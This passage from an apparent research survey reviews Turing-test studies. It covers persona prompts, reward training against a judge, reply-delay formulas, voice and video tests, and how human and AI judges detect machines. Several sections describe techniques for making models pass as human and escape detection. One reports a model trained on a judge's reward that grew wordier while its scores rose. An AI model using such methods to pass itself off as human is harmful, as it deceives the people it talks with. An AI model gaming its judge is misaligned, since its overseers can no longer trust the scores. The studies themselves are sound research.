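Sixty-nine people played doctors and chatted with two models at once, both playing the same patient, then said which seemed more human. The trained Qwen model scored 61.8%, the original 53.6% and GPT-4o-mini 34.3%. A verdict of "likely" counted as three quarters of a win. The scores compare the models only with each other, since no human played the patient.

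The improvement is also less certain than it looks. The totals imply that only 108 of the 326 comparisons were between the trained model and its original. The published percentages could have occurred even if those two had tied and the trained model had beaten GPT-4o-mini by a wider margin than the original did. Still, brevity was among the most common reasons people gave for their choices, so HAL seems to have identified a quality they care about.

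### Whether a stylistic cue can last

HAL turns a list of cues into a list of things to train away, and it isn't even necessary to write the list. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a small model directly on a judge's verdicts. The judge, another language model, saw some of a real user's past messages and two possible next ones, one real and one by the model. It gave a score s from 1 (surely the real one is human) to 7 (surely the model's is), and the model's reward was

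$$\frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

The cap at 5 exists because in early trials the model learned to look more human to the judge than the human did. When 360 people made the same kind of choice, they picked the trained model's chat message over the human-written one 57% of the time, and its Reddit comment 50% of the time.

The method depends on the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained to score well with a language model judge became wordier and worse at predicting what people say, while their scores kept rising. Results from the people in Wang and colleagues' study are some evidence that this didn't happen there, at least for single messages.

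Suppose, then, that a designer knows a cue and can control it. People show it in 30% of conversations, and the machine shows it at a rate m that the designer chooses. If judges in a three-party test always pick the witness who shows the cue, and otherwise toss a coin, the machine's win rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(m - 0.3)$$

If judges trust the cue, the designer should have the machine use it every time, which wins 85% of games. This is roughly what happened in Finland, where judges trusted colloquial language and the model used it. But if judges start rejecting the witness who shows the cue, the same machine wins only 15%. The only safe choice is to match the human rate of 30%, and then judges learn nothing from the cue. So a cue shouldn't stay useful for long if both sides understand it and the machine can adjust it freely.

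Some cues are hard to remove. In Pagan and colleagues' experiments, replies that were harder to detect also differed more from what the real users had said. Toxicity remained a useful clue, perhaps because companies don't want their models to insult people. Removing one difference can also expose another. On X, hashtags and emojis were among the best clues before the researchers improved the prompts, and average word length was the best clue afterwards. Some difference of this sort may always remain, but it changes with the model and the prompt, and a person reading eight short messages is unlikely to notice that the words are slightly too long.

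Neat, formal writing still helps judges identify machines that nobody has tried to disguise. A stranger online who answers a casual question with three balanced, courteous paragraphs is quite likely to be an AI assistant that hasn't been given a persona. Typos and slang don't reliably indicate a human, since a machine can now be made to produce them with one line of instructions. A judge who relies on neatness will catch careless operators but will also accuse some people who punctuate carefully.

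## Timing, turn-taking and voice

People talking aloud settle who speaks next many times a minute, mostly without noticing. Typed chat removes nearly all of this coordination, so machines don't need to manage it in a standard Turing test. Tests with sound or video require it and have been much harder for machines.

### How people take turns

In 1974 Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson, three founders of the study of everyday conversation, described how speakers manage without a chairman. A turn is made up of units, such as a sentence, a phrase or a single word, and listeners can usually predict where a unit will end. At each possible ending, these rules apply in order:

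1. If the speaker has picked someone, for example by asking them a question, that person should speak.
2. If not, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may carry on until the next possible ending.

The rules also account for a lot of overlap. When the speaker hasn't picked who talks next, two people may start at the same moment, and one of them usually drops out. Overlap also occurs when someone asks "Are you coming on Friday?" and then adds "with Tom?" just as the other person begins to answer.

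Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages in 2009. The average gap between question and answer was about 0.2 seconds, and each language's average was within about 0.25 seconds of that. People need about 0.6 seconds to name an object in a picture, so anyone who answers within 0.2 seconds must have started preparing the answer before the question ended.

Listeners say "mm-hm" and "uh-huh" to show that they are following and don't want the turn. Linguists call these short responses backchannels, and a speaker who stops hearing them on the phone will soon ask if anyone is there. Speakers also correct themselves mid-sentence ("on Tues– no, Wednesday") and say "um" to hold the turn while they look for a word.

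Tufts Now's *Researchers discover why AI does a poor job of knowing when to* (2024) describes an experiment in which a language model given transcribed conversations was far worse than people at finding the points where another speaker could come in. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which contains a vast amount of writing and very little transcribed speech. Transcripts also leave out pitch and pace, which help listeners tell when a speaker is about to finish.

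### What typed chat leaves out

In a typed chat, a witness writes a message in private and sends it when it is finished. The judge doesn't have to predict where it will end, and can't murmur "mm-hm" halfway through or talk over it. If the witness types "Tues" and then changes it to "Wednesday" before sending, the judge doesn't see the correction.

Ordinary texting keeps a little of the untidiness of speech, since people send several messages in a row or correct a typo in a second message. Jones and Bergen prevented this by allowing only one message at a time. The Finnish judges saw both answers together, so they couldn't tell who had replied first.

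The only timing left in the American games was how long each reply took. Without some adjustment this would have exposed the models, which can produce a paragraph in a second or two. Jones and Bergen therefore held back each reply. On average, the delay in seconds was

$$1 + 0.3\,n + 0.03\,m + 0.6$$

where n is the number of characters in the reply and m is the number in the message it answers. The last three terms varied at random around these values, so that two replies of the same length didn't take exactly the same time.

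Suppose the judge sends 40 characters and the model answers with 30. The delay is about 1 + 9 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 11.8 seconds, including 9 seconds for the time a person would need to type the reply. At five characters to a word, 0.3 seconds per character is 40 words a minute, a believable speed for a casual typist. The 1.2 seconds for reading the judge's message is equivalent to 400 words a minute, which is rather fast.

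Under this formula, a 150-character reply takes about 48 seconds, and one of the maximum 300 characters takes more than a minute and a half, nearly a third of a five-minute game. The persona's very short messages therefore also made the model reply faster.

### Reply time as a cue

The formula takes no account of how hard a question is. Turing's imaginary witness took about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers. If a judge typed that sum in 18 characters and the model answered correctly with six digits, the answer would arrive after about four seconds. Few people could do it that fast without a calculator. (A model with the persona might well avoid the problem by typing "nah".)

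In Jacquet and colleagues' experiment, people took longer to answer irrelevant messages, which indicates that reply time depends on what the message says. Jones and Bergen's formula adds no more delay for a baffling message than for a dull one of the same length. A judge could in principle send both kinds and compare the waits. But a person may also be slow because of an interruption such as a phone call, and the judge in a three-party test is also handling a second conversation, so a few replies would give a very noisy measurement.

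Some experimental evidence suggests that delays make a program seem more human. In 2018 Ulrich Gnewuch and colleagues had people use a customer-service chatbot that replied either almost at once or after a delay that depended on the complexity of the messages. Those who waited rated the chatbot as more human and were more satisfied with it. But rating how human a chatbot seems is different from deciding whether a person is typing, and a slightly higher rating might not change anyone's verdict. Jones and Bergen didn't vary the delay, so we can't tell from their win rates how much it helped.

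Reply time is probably useful to a judge only when a reply arrives too fast for a person to have typed it. Nobody can type 200 well-formed characters in two seconds, although a person might paste them. A judge can learn almost nothing from a believable delay, because a programmer can add one with a single line of code.

### Phone calls written by models

Typed chat might hide a weakness in how models use the small words that hold spoken conversation together. Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, looked for it by having models write telephone conversations. They compared these with transcripts from Switchboard, a collection of about 2,500 real calls in which American strangers discussed a set topic. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models, Vicuna and Wayfarer, each wrote about 200 calls per set of instructions, matched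 to real ones by topic and by the speakers' age, gender and education. These figures are for the main part of the call:

| Who produced the call | Words per turn | "Uh-huh" per 100 words | "Oh" per 100 words | "Okay" per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 53 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, told to use these words | 56 | 0.12 | 1.19 | 0.01 |
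| Claude, told to use these words | 78 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Vicuna, told to use these words | 17 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Wayfarer, told to use these words | 19 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

Turn length is the most obvious difference. A GPT-4 caller spoke nearly four times as many words per turn as a human caller, and a Claude caller spoke more than five times as many.

Counting "uh-huh" per 100 words makes the instructed versions of GPT-4 and Claude look worse than they were, because their long turns gave them fewer chances to say it. Per turn, people said it about 0.14 times, Claude 0.11 and GPT-4 0.07. People say "uh-huh" and leave the turn with the other speaker, but the models, which had been told to use the word, often followed it with a full turn of their own, so it no longer served that purpose.

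"Oh" normally marks that the speaker has just learned or realised something. Mayor and colleagues report that the Claude version in the table began 77% of its turns with it. That doesn't quite match the rate per 100 words, which suggests about one "oh" every two turns, but both figures are well above the human rate of about one turn in twelve.

Real callers took about 12 turns to get to their topic, and the models took between 4 and 10. Nearly every model-written call included "how are you", which appeared in fewer than 30% of the real ones. When told to open with greetings and small talk, GPT-4 and Claude also said "nice to meet you" in more than 80% of calls, compared with 23% for people. A judge who reads only one call would find either phrase normal. As with the metaphor of time as a river, the models differ from people in how often they use these phrases.

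A person who simply announces that they want to end a call may seem rude, so people often exchange an "okay" or two first, which lets each check that the other is ready to stop. "Okay" appeared in 83% of the real closings but was almost absent from the models' closings. The speakers in the models' calls instead expressed great pleasure at having talked and sometimes made appointments to meet. Real callers may say "talk to you soon" to a stranger, but they rarely arrange a meeting.

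GPT-4 and Claude also agreed with themselves too much. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 began about a quarter of its turns with "absolutely" and used "I couldn't agree more" in another 7.5%. On a measure of how similar consecutive turns are in meaning, calls by GPT-4 and Claude scored between 0.78 and 0.86, while real calls scored between 0.55 and 0.57. Length may explain some of this difference, since two long turns on one topic are likely to share more content than two short ones. Vicuna and Wayfarer, whose turns were nearly as short as people's, scored close to real calls.

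In a second study, people judged whether excerpts came from real or model-written calls, and the model-written ones did not consistently pass as real. Lucas Bietti, one of the researchers, told Norwegian SciTech News (*Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people*, 2025) that better models will probably narrow the gap but key differences are likely to remain.

The models are old, and their instructions shaped the result. The researchers asked for 50 turns and started each GPT-4 and Claude call with two hellos, which left little room for a natural opening. One model also played both callers, so it could reinforce its own habits, whereas a person might have cut off an 80-word turn. The strongest evidence is that an explicit request to use "uh-huh" produced the word without the behaviour, because persona prompts rely on this kind of instruction.

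### A Turing test by ear

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first Turing test for speech-to-speech systems, which answer speech with speech. They tested nine: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3, Kimi-K1.5, ChatGLM-4.5, Hunyuan-TurboS, Doubao-Pro 1.5 and iFLYTEK-Spark. Twenty-eight volunteers from ten countries and regions talked with the systems in a recording studio, usually for 20 to 60 seconds, about everyday topics in Chinese or English.

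In early trials, the systems tended to say they were assistants. So in some recordings the volunteer set the tone of a chat between people by opening with an opinion, such as not understanding people who shower in the morning. In others, someone first read the system a role aloud, such as the volunteer's mother discussing an exam grade, or a friend just back from Europe who should sound more human.

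For comparison, the researchers recorded people talking with each other and took more human dialogues from existing collections. They also used speech synthesis to make 144 "pseudo-human" dialogues from scripts. Some scripts were lightly edited human conversations, and the others were written by GPT-4o.

The judges were 397 players of an online game. In each round they listened to five recordings, decided whether the second speaker in each was a person or a machine, and earned points for being right. By mid-September 2025 they had made 2,968 judgments.

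| Second speaker | Human judges correct | Nine AI judges correct, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 70% | 62% |
| A speech-to-speech system | 84% | 40% |
| Speech synthesis reading a script | 64% | 31% |
| All recordings | 73% | 45% |

No system came close to passing. Judges took the systems for human in between 7% and 31% of cases, depending on the system, and real people in 87% of English recordings and 70% of Chinese ones. (The combined figure for real people is also 70%, which suggests that nearly all these judgments were of Chinese recordings and that the English figure rests on very few.)

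This result is striking because the judges couldn't ask questions and heard less than a minute. The researchers also prepared the recordings in ways that mostly favoured the machines. They removed dialogues in which a system revealed what it was. They evened out the pauses between speakers, which hid any slowness, and dropped many human dialogues with interruptions because most of the systems couldn't interrupt. The test therefore provides very little evidence about turn-taking. Judges recognised the machines mainly by how they sounded and what they said, and might have found it even easier with the original pauses.

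To find out what gave the systems away, Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings from 1 to 5 on 18 qualities. The systems scored close to people on remembering what had been said, on logical coherence and on pronunciation. They did badly in other ways:

- Their rhythm and intonation were too regular, and they stressed the wrong words or none.
- They rarely said "um", hedged with words like "probably", or audibly took a breath.
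- Their voices conveyed even less emotion than their words did.
- They agreed, apologised and thanked people too much, in language that sounded written.

When a volunteer mentioned five days of travel in Korea, a typical reply called it "absolutely amazing" and a "fantastic choice". The telephone callers GPT-4 invented also overused "absolutely". A persona prompt can tone down the enthusiasm in text, but written instructions do less to correct misplaced stress in speech.

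The scripted dialogues help to separate the effect of the voice from that of the conversation. Judges took the synthetic voices in them for people in 36% of cases, more often than they did any of the nine systems. Those voices didn't have to listen or respond to anyone, and the researchers had set natural gaps of about 0.2 seconds between their turns. So voice quality explains part of the systems' failure, and having to hold a conversation explains some of the rest.

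Judges most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, and those least familiar were right 64% of the time. In Jones and Bergen's typed games, experience with chatbots wasn't consistently related to accuracy. Perhaps people who often hear synthetic voices learn what they sound like, whereas typed personas have no such constant trait to learn. But age may also explain some of the difference, since younger judges did better and may have been more familiar with AI.

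The nine AI judges averaged 45%, but would have averaged about 49%, which is chance, if people and machines had been equally common in the recordings. About a third of the recordings had a human second speaker and two thirds a machine, so a judge that always answered "machine" would have scored 67%, more than any of the nine. Several leaned heavily towards answering "human" instead. GPT-4o's audio version recognised 96% of the people and only 1% of the scripted synthetic voices, because it called nearly everything human.

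The researchers trained a model to predict the 18 ratings and classify each recording from them. It was correct 96% of the time, and 97% of the time on samples from three other collections of speech. As with word associations, a program trained on labelled examples could use evidence that people partly missed and untrained AI judges hardly used.

### Waiting for silence

Live conversation adds the problem of knowing when to speak. Most commercial voice systems treat a silence of a certain length as the end of the user's turn, according to Tavus, a San Francisco company that makes talking video avatars. No setting works well, because a shorter wait causes more interruptions and a longer one causes more awkward pauses. If the system waits 0.7 seconds, for example, all its answers come later than the fifth of a second that is usual in human conversation, and it still interrupts whenever a user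 stops for a full second to think.

A judge on a live call can easily test turn-taking by stopping in the middle of a sentence. After "I was going to ask my sister if she…" most people will wait or suggest an ending. A system that relies only on silence to tell when a speaker has finished will reply as if the sentence were complete.

Many systems lose more time because they work as a relay. One program transcribes the user's speech, a language model answers the transcript, and other programs turn the answer into a voice and perhaps a face. Each step adds delay, and the transcript leaves out the user's tone of voice, so the language model has only the words to work from. On NVIDIA's *VideoFDB*, a benchmark based on 237 clips of natural video calls, the timing figure is 900 milliseconds for real people and 2,840 and 3,520 for two relay systems built on Gemini 2.5. The relays therefore took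 three to four times as long as people. The benchmark must time something other than the gap after a simple question, because people's figure is much longer than a fifth of a second.

A system that responds quickly doesn't necessarily converse well. In NVIDIA's tests of voice-only systems, response times ranged from 800 to 5,000 milliseconds, and the fastest system, VITA-1.5, had the second-lowest overall score for response quality.

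Software can instead predict who should speak next, as people do. A "full-duplex" system listens while it speaks, so it can say "mm-hm" without taking the turn, or stop when the user interrupts. Tavus's turn-taking model Sparrow-2, from August 2026, decides a hundred times a second whether to listen, wait or speak.

### One minute on video

On 1 October 2026, Tavus announced a full-duplex video system in *Griffin* and called it the first model to pass a live video Turing test. People had a one-minute video call with the system without knowing what it was, and 48% of them believed they had talked to a real person. The company's earlier systems had convinced at most 2%. Alvy (2026), in *Griffin, la IA que vuelve a poner el test de Turing*, gives the counts as 26 of 54 people for Griffin and 1 of 41 (2.4%) for its predecessor.

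Griffin combines seeing, hearing, speaking and moving in one system, which updates its choice of action more than once a second. In the company's demonstration, it passes a test in which the caller asks it to show a thumb, and it comments on an ugly jersey without being asked. The typed tests gave little opportunity for this kind of initiative.

The improvement over the older system is too large to be luck. With so few people, the true rate for Griffin could be from about 35% to 61%, but the rate for its predecessor is unlikely to be above 13%. The older system's results also show that people on such calls could recognise at least one machine, which is part of what ELIZA showed in Jones and Bergen's work. But Griffin differs from its predecessor in picture, voice and movements as well as timing, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these convinced people.

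As in any two-party test, the 48% can't be interpreted without knowing how often callers would have believed that a real person was real, and that number is missing. If real people convinced 90% of callers, someone judging equal numbers of people and Griffins would be right 71% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. If real people convinced only 60%, because the call was one minute of awkward video with a stranger, the judge would be right 56% of the time, and Griffin would be close to indistinguishable from a person in that setting. Real speakers in the audio test were accepted as human at least 70% of the time, but those judges heard recordings and knew that some of the voices were machines.

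The callers' expectations also matter. A person who isn't looking for a machine may blame an odd pause on a bad connection, just as the participants in the WhatsApp experiment excused a partner who forgot their names. One minute also leaves little time for a caller who does become suspicious to check. Alvy writes that a neutral team would need to see the full method and the complete calls before anyone could assess the claim. Until then, the result is reasonable evidence that the system can pass as human for the first minute with many people who haven't been warned, but weak evidence of how it would do against a judge who is trying to detect it.

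Timing may still help such a judge. In *首次通过“视频图灵测试”,新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, 张 (2026) writes that Griffin came close to the human reference on NVIDIA's benchmark for generating behaviour, and that the main remaining gap was its slower responses. Nearly half of the callers either didn't notice the delay or didn't think it meant anything.

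## Why judges miss differences that are there

Griffin was slow to respond, which its callers could have noticed, but nearly half of them took it for a person. To tell whether judges missed a difference or the software imitated people well, researchers have to measure separately whether the conversation contains a difference (encoding) and whether judges use it (readout).

### Sensitivity in a forced choice

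Suppose a judge reads two texts, one after the other, and has to say which one a machine wrote. The percentage of correct choices depends partly on how well the judge can tell the texts apart and partly on habit, because some judges tend to pick the first text whatever it contains. Psychologists separate the two with a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"). They count how often the judge says "first" when the machine's text really is first (the hit rate, H), and how often the judge says it when the machine's text is second (the false alarm rate, F). Then

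$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

A judge who is right 65% of the time in either order has a hit rate of 65% and a false alarm rate of 35%, which gives a d′ of 0.77. Another judge tends to say "first", doing so 85% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. This judge is right only 62.5% of the time but has a d′ of 0.78, so the lower accuracy comes entirely from favoring "first".

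A judge with a d′ of 0 can't tell the texts apart, but a judge with a negative d′ consistently picks the wrong one and so must be reacting to a real difference between them.

### Two answers about a short story

Zhao and colleagues measured d′ with 3,824 judges. They used stories from the Strange Stories test, a psychological test of how well people understand what others are thinking. Each story involves something like a lie, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding, and ends with a question about what a character thinks or does. Each judge read one story and two answers to its question, one from a person and one from a GPT model. Half the judges had to find the AI's answer and half the human's. Each judge made one choice, rated their confidence and explained the decision.

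The researchers used eight stories and about 120 pairs of answers each for GPT-4 and GPT-5. They kept only correct answers, so judges couldn't succeed by spotting who had misunderstood the story. Each model also judged its own generation's answers.

| Judge | Source of the AI answers | d′ when looking for the AI text | d′ when looking for the human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
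| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

Against GPT-5, people were right about 65% of the time when they looked for the AI text and about 55% when they looked for the human one. GPT-5's own scores, converted in the same way, mean about 85% correct, but the true figure is probably nearer 90% because of how Zhao and colleagues calculated d′. They calculated it separately for each pair of answers, from eight judgments, and adjusted the rates because z is infinite at 100%. With this adjustment, even a judge who was right all eight times would get a d′ of only 2.56.

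People did clearly better when they looked for the AI text than when they looked for the human one, even though finding either one also identifies the other. They may have a more definite idea of how a machine writes than of how a person does. The standard Turing test asks judges to find the human, so it might be worth asking them to find the machine instead.

### Where the information was

To measure encoding, Zhao and colleagues described each answer by 12 features, including its length, typos, punctuation, level of detail and redundancy (repeating a point or restating the question). They fitted a statistical model that used the differences between two answers to predict which one a human wrote. It was right for 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of those with GPT-5. It isn't clear whether they tested the model on answers it hadn't been fitted to, so these figures may be somewhat too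 high. But GPT-5 did nearly as well when it acted as a judge without labelled examples, which is separate evidence that the source could be identified from the answers.

None of the 12 features was obscure, since the researchers chose them from explanations the judges had given. GPT-4's answers stood out mainly because they were longer than people's, had fewer typos and were more repetitive. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's, and the best remaining clues were more punctuation for their length and fewer typos.

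For readout, the researchers fitted the same kind of model to the judges' choices, to see which features had influenced them. They compared the two sets of weights with a measure they call alignment:

$$\frac{\sum e_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum r_i^2}}$$

where each e is a feature's weight as real evidence and each r is the weight that judges gave it. Alignment is 1 if judges weigh the features in exactly the right proportions, and −1 if they use them all backwards.

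People's alignment in the two tasks was 0.78 and 0.70 for GPT-4's answers, but only 0.62 and 0.35 for GPT-5's. GPT-5 as a judge reached 0.92 in both tasks. GPT-4 as a judge scored 0.57 when looking for the AI text and −0.76 when looking for the human text, because it tended to pick the longer answer in both tasks.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were still using rules of thumb that had worked on older models, such as treating a long answer as a machine's. That is probably part of the explanation, but the remaining clues may also be harder to see. A reader notices at a glance that one answer is twice as long as the other, but would have to count to find that it has more commas per sentence, so judges could miss a clue like this even if they knew to look for it.

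### Whether judges can say what they relied on

Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the judges' written explanations by feature, then compared the features judges cited with those that predicted their choices. They call a judge's access to their own reasons meta-readout. In the experiments with GPT-4's answers, people's explanations had an alignment of about 0.63 with their choices. In the experiments with GPT-5's answers, people's explanations still aligned better with their choices than GPT-5's did, which scored 0.30.

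GPT-5 was good at naming the features it relied on but got the direction of several wrong. It listed an analytical tone, easy readability and plenty of detail as signs of AI, but it was more likely to judge answers with these features to be human. Someone who followed its advice on recognising machine text would use those three features backwards.

The human result can't show that any individual knew their own reasons, because each person made only one choice. It only compares the reasons people gave on average with what influenced them on average. And when people looked for GPT-5's answers, the features they mentioned matched the ones that predicted their choices no better than chance.

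Each of these texts was a single answer about a short story, with no follow-up questions, and the models had not been told to imitate a person. Typos and punctuation are among the easiest things to change with a persona prompt. The 92.5% therefore applies to GPT-5's ordinary writing and may be much too high for GPT-5 when it is prompted to pass as human.

A similar gap appears with even shorter texts. Human judges did little better than guessing on Zhang and colleagues' word associations, but a trained classifier recognised 91% of the machines' answers, according to a summary from Harvard.

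### AI judges of conversations

The idea of using a machine as the judge goes back to Stuart Watt's "inverted" Turing test, proposed in 1996. Watt wanted to know whether a machine has the same intuitions about minds as people do, so to pass, it had to judge as well as they did. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges the same 557 games that HAL started from. Human judges had been right in 55% of those games.

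Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% of the games and GPT-5.5 in 76%, while the much older GPT-4 was right in 48%. Letting Opus reason at length before answering made almost no difference. The best judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how likely a language model would be to produce the same words. It was right 89% of the time when it saw only the witnesses' messages. Its accuracy was 77% when it classified one conversation at a time instead of choosing between two.

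Persona prompts greatly reduced the accuracy of both language-model judges and human judges. Opus 4.6 fell from 96% against machines without a persona to 59% against machines with one, and human judges fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same, so the messages GPT-4.5 and LLaMA wrote while playing a slangy 19-year-old still contained enough information to identify them, though much of it was in word probabilities that no person could estimate by reading. GPTZero was right in only 59% of the games with ELIZA, presumably because ELIZA's stock replies don't resemble a language model's writing, while both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time.

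*When machines judge humanness*, a study reported in October 2026, seems to contradict all this. Seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questioned hidden participants, who were either people or other chatbots. The judges could ask up to ten questions. They identified an AI participant as AI in only three tests. On average, they gave the AI participants an 88% chance of being human and the people 78%.

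*AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports 98 tests, while the paper's abstract reports 238. The smaller figure probably covers only the tests with an AI participant, since seven judges questioning seven models under two kinds of instructions would make 98. The other 140 tests would then have been with people, and the chatbot judges would have identified about 3% of the machines.

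Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a German study in which people also did better than chatbots. Ten people and six chatbots read 140 self-descriptions, half written by people and half by seven language models. The people identified the source correctly 83% of the time and the chatbots 67%, though the two best chatbots matched the average person.

| What the judge had | Disguise | AI judge | AI judge correct | People correct |
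|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers about a story | None | GPT-5 | 85–90% | 65% or 55%, depending on the task |
| One self-description | None | Six chatbots | 67% | 83% |
| Two conversations | No persona | Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 69% |
| Two conversations | Persona | Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 40% |
| One witness to question | Minimal or structured prompt | Seven chatbots from early 2025 | About 3% of machines caught | Not tested |

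Several differences between the studies help explain the conflict. A judge choosing between two texts must call one of them a machine's, but the seven chatbots judged one witness at a time and could call everyone human. They called nearly everyone human, and a judge with such a strong leaning would catch few machines even if it were good at telling machines from people. The chatbots were also bad at this, since they rated the machines as more human than the people.

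The age of the chatbot judges probably matters as much. The October report was recent, but the seven chatbots dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Older models did about as well as guessing or worse on Hager and colleagues' test, and GPT-4 also did badly with Zhao and colleagues' stories. A current model might do far better at live questioning.

The seven chatbots may also have asked the wrong questions. They asked most often about emotions, memory and behaviour, and the reasons they gave for their verdicts were mostly about whether a personality or an emotion seemed authentic, but language models write convincingly about all of these.

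The Mainz result fits the same pattern, since people can evidently use clues quite well when they are obvious. Some of the texts came from models as old as ChatGPT-3.5, and none of the models had been told to pass as human. People recognised the texts mainly by their length and their stilted, technical language, which are roughly the clues that worked on GPT-4's answers to the Strange Stories.

### Questioning and reading

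A judge who can ask questions should have an advantage over someone who only reads the transcript afterwards, because the judge can follow up on a suspicious answer and see how long each reply takes. Researchers call a test judged only from the transcript a displaced test.

In an early comparison, reported in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), judges who held the conversations were right 64.8% of the time, while people who only read transcripts were right 48.6% of the time. GPT-4, judging the same sort of transcript, was right 36.4% of the time. The gap between the two human groups may reflect the advantage of asking questions, but the groups came from different populations, which could also have caused it.

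Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, repeated the comparison with students from one population. In 616 two-party games, the questioners were right 64% of the time. Fifty other students then read 50 transcripts each and were right 60% of the time, a four-point difference that could easily be due to chance.

A judge who always answered "AI" would also have been right 64% of the time, because 395 of the 616 games had a machine witness. With human and machine witnesses weighted equally, the questioners' accuracy was about 65% and the readers' about 63%. Both groups had some ability to tell people from machines, but questioning added very little.

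This seems to conflict with Schnell's argument that a good questioner can draw out differences that a finished text doesn't show. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the questioners may not have made full use of the chance to interact. That is plausible, since a judge who makes small talk for five minutes learns about as much as someone who reads the transcript. Readers also missed little by not seeing the timing of replies, because the machine's delays depended on the length of its messages. To test the value of questioning properly, researchers would need to compare readers with judges who had been taught which questions to ask.

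### More time

Temtsin and colleagues argue that looser tests make passing too easy. In their own test, judges had unlimited time and nearly all of them identified the machine. It would have failed under any scoring rule, so their stricter scoring can't have decided the result.

Unlimited time may have helped, but it isn't enough, since Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish judges also had it and did no better than guessing. The model they faced was about two years newer than GPT-4-Turbo and wrote colloquially instead of formally. Those two differences seem a more likely explanation than the rules, although no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

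Longer transcripts didn't reliably help human or AI judges in Hager and colleagues' data. More messages give a judge more evidence, but they also give a machine with a persona more chances to seem like a consistent person. Very few of the transcripts were long, so the data are weak evidence about conversations of an hour or more.

### Practice and experience with chatbots

The evidence on whether practice makes judges more accurate is mixed, as it was in Jones and Bergen's three-party games. Readers in the 2024 displaced test improved as they read more transcripts, but those in the 2025 repetition didn't, even after 50.

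Practice may do so little partly because judges didn't find out whether they were right until the experiment was over, if at all. A judge who believes slang is a sign of a human can apply this rule 50 times without discovering it is wrong. People get even less feedback in everyday life, because they rarely learn that a stranger they chatted with was a program.

The results on experience with chatbots also conflict. People more familiar with AI were more accurate in Li and colleagues' speech test, but not in Jones and Bergen's typed games. Rathi and colleagues also found no relation, and their participants' estimates of their own accuracy didn't predict how accurate they were.

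Zhao and colleagues' results may reconcile these findings. Frequent chatbot users were no better than others at recognising GPT-4's answers, whose length was obvious to everybody. They were better at recognising GPT-5's, and their choices showed that this was because they gave weight to punctuation and typos, while other people relied on length. They had this advantage only when asked to find the AI text, not when asked to find the human one.

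Using chatbots probably teaches people what an ordinary chatbot sounds like, but that helps much less when the machine has been prompted to avoid that style, as in most of the games that Jones, Bergen and Rathi ran. Experience could even make people worse judges if they conclude that anything that doesn't sound like a chatbot must be a person.

### People taken for machines

Judges also mistake people for machines. In the first Loebner contest in 1991, three judges took Cynthia Clay, a human witness whose topic was Shakespeare, for a machine. According to Shieber, at least one of them thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Clay's knowledge was unusual for a person, but it was far more unusual for a 1991 program, and a judge needs to consider both. The same reasoning would be much better today, when language models can show such knowledge.

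Judges often misidentify both bots and people. In 2023 AI21 Labs ran an online game called "Human or Not", in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with either a person or a bot. Players recognised bots 60% of the time, according to *Who are you?*, and people 73% of the time, according to The Jerusalem Post. Other two-party tests have produced similar figures.

| Test | People judged to be machines | Machines judged to be people |
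|---|---|---|
| "Human or Not" | 27% | 40% |
| *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, GPT-4 with its best prompt | 34% | 50% |
| Rathi and colleagues, questioners | 29% | 40% |
| Rathi and colleagues, readers | 27% | 47% |

Error rates like these would make most accusations false where machines are rare. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 accounts on a forum are bots, and that users judge the accounts as accurately as the players of "Human or Not" did. They would correctly accuse 30 bots and wrongly accuse about 257 people, so about nine out of ten accusations would be false. Users who thought bots were rare would probably be less suspicious, but then they would miss more bots.

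Rathi and colleagues describe a game in which the judge was completely confident that a human witness was an AI. The witness had mentioned bringing chips and guacamole to a "friendsgiving", a Thanksgiving dinner with friends. The judge asked, "Who brings chips and guac to friendsgiving", and found the replies robotic. In another game, a judge was equally sure that GPT-4o was human after it wrote "hbu" and "prob".

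A detail like the guacamole should count in a person's favour, because it is specific, slightly odd and fits the conversation. The judge seems to have compared it with what people normally bring to such a dinner and counted the difference against the witness. A human witness who has had an unusual life, or writes unusually well, runs the same risk.

In a three-party test, a judge who picks the machine as the human also rejects a real person. When GPT-4.5 used its persona, judges rejected nearly three in four of the people who played against it.

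### More human than people

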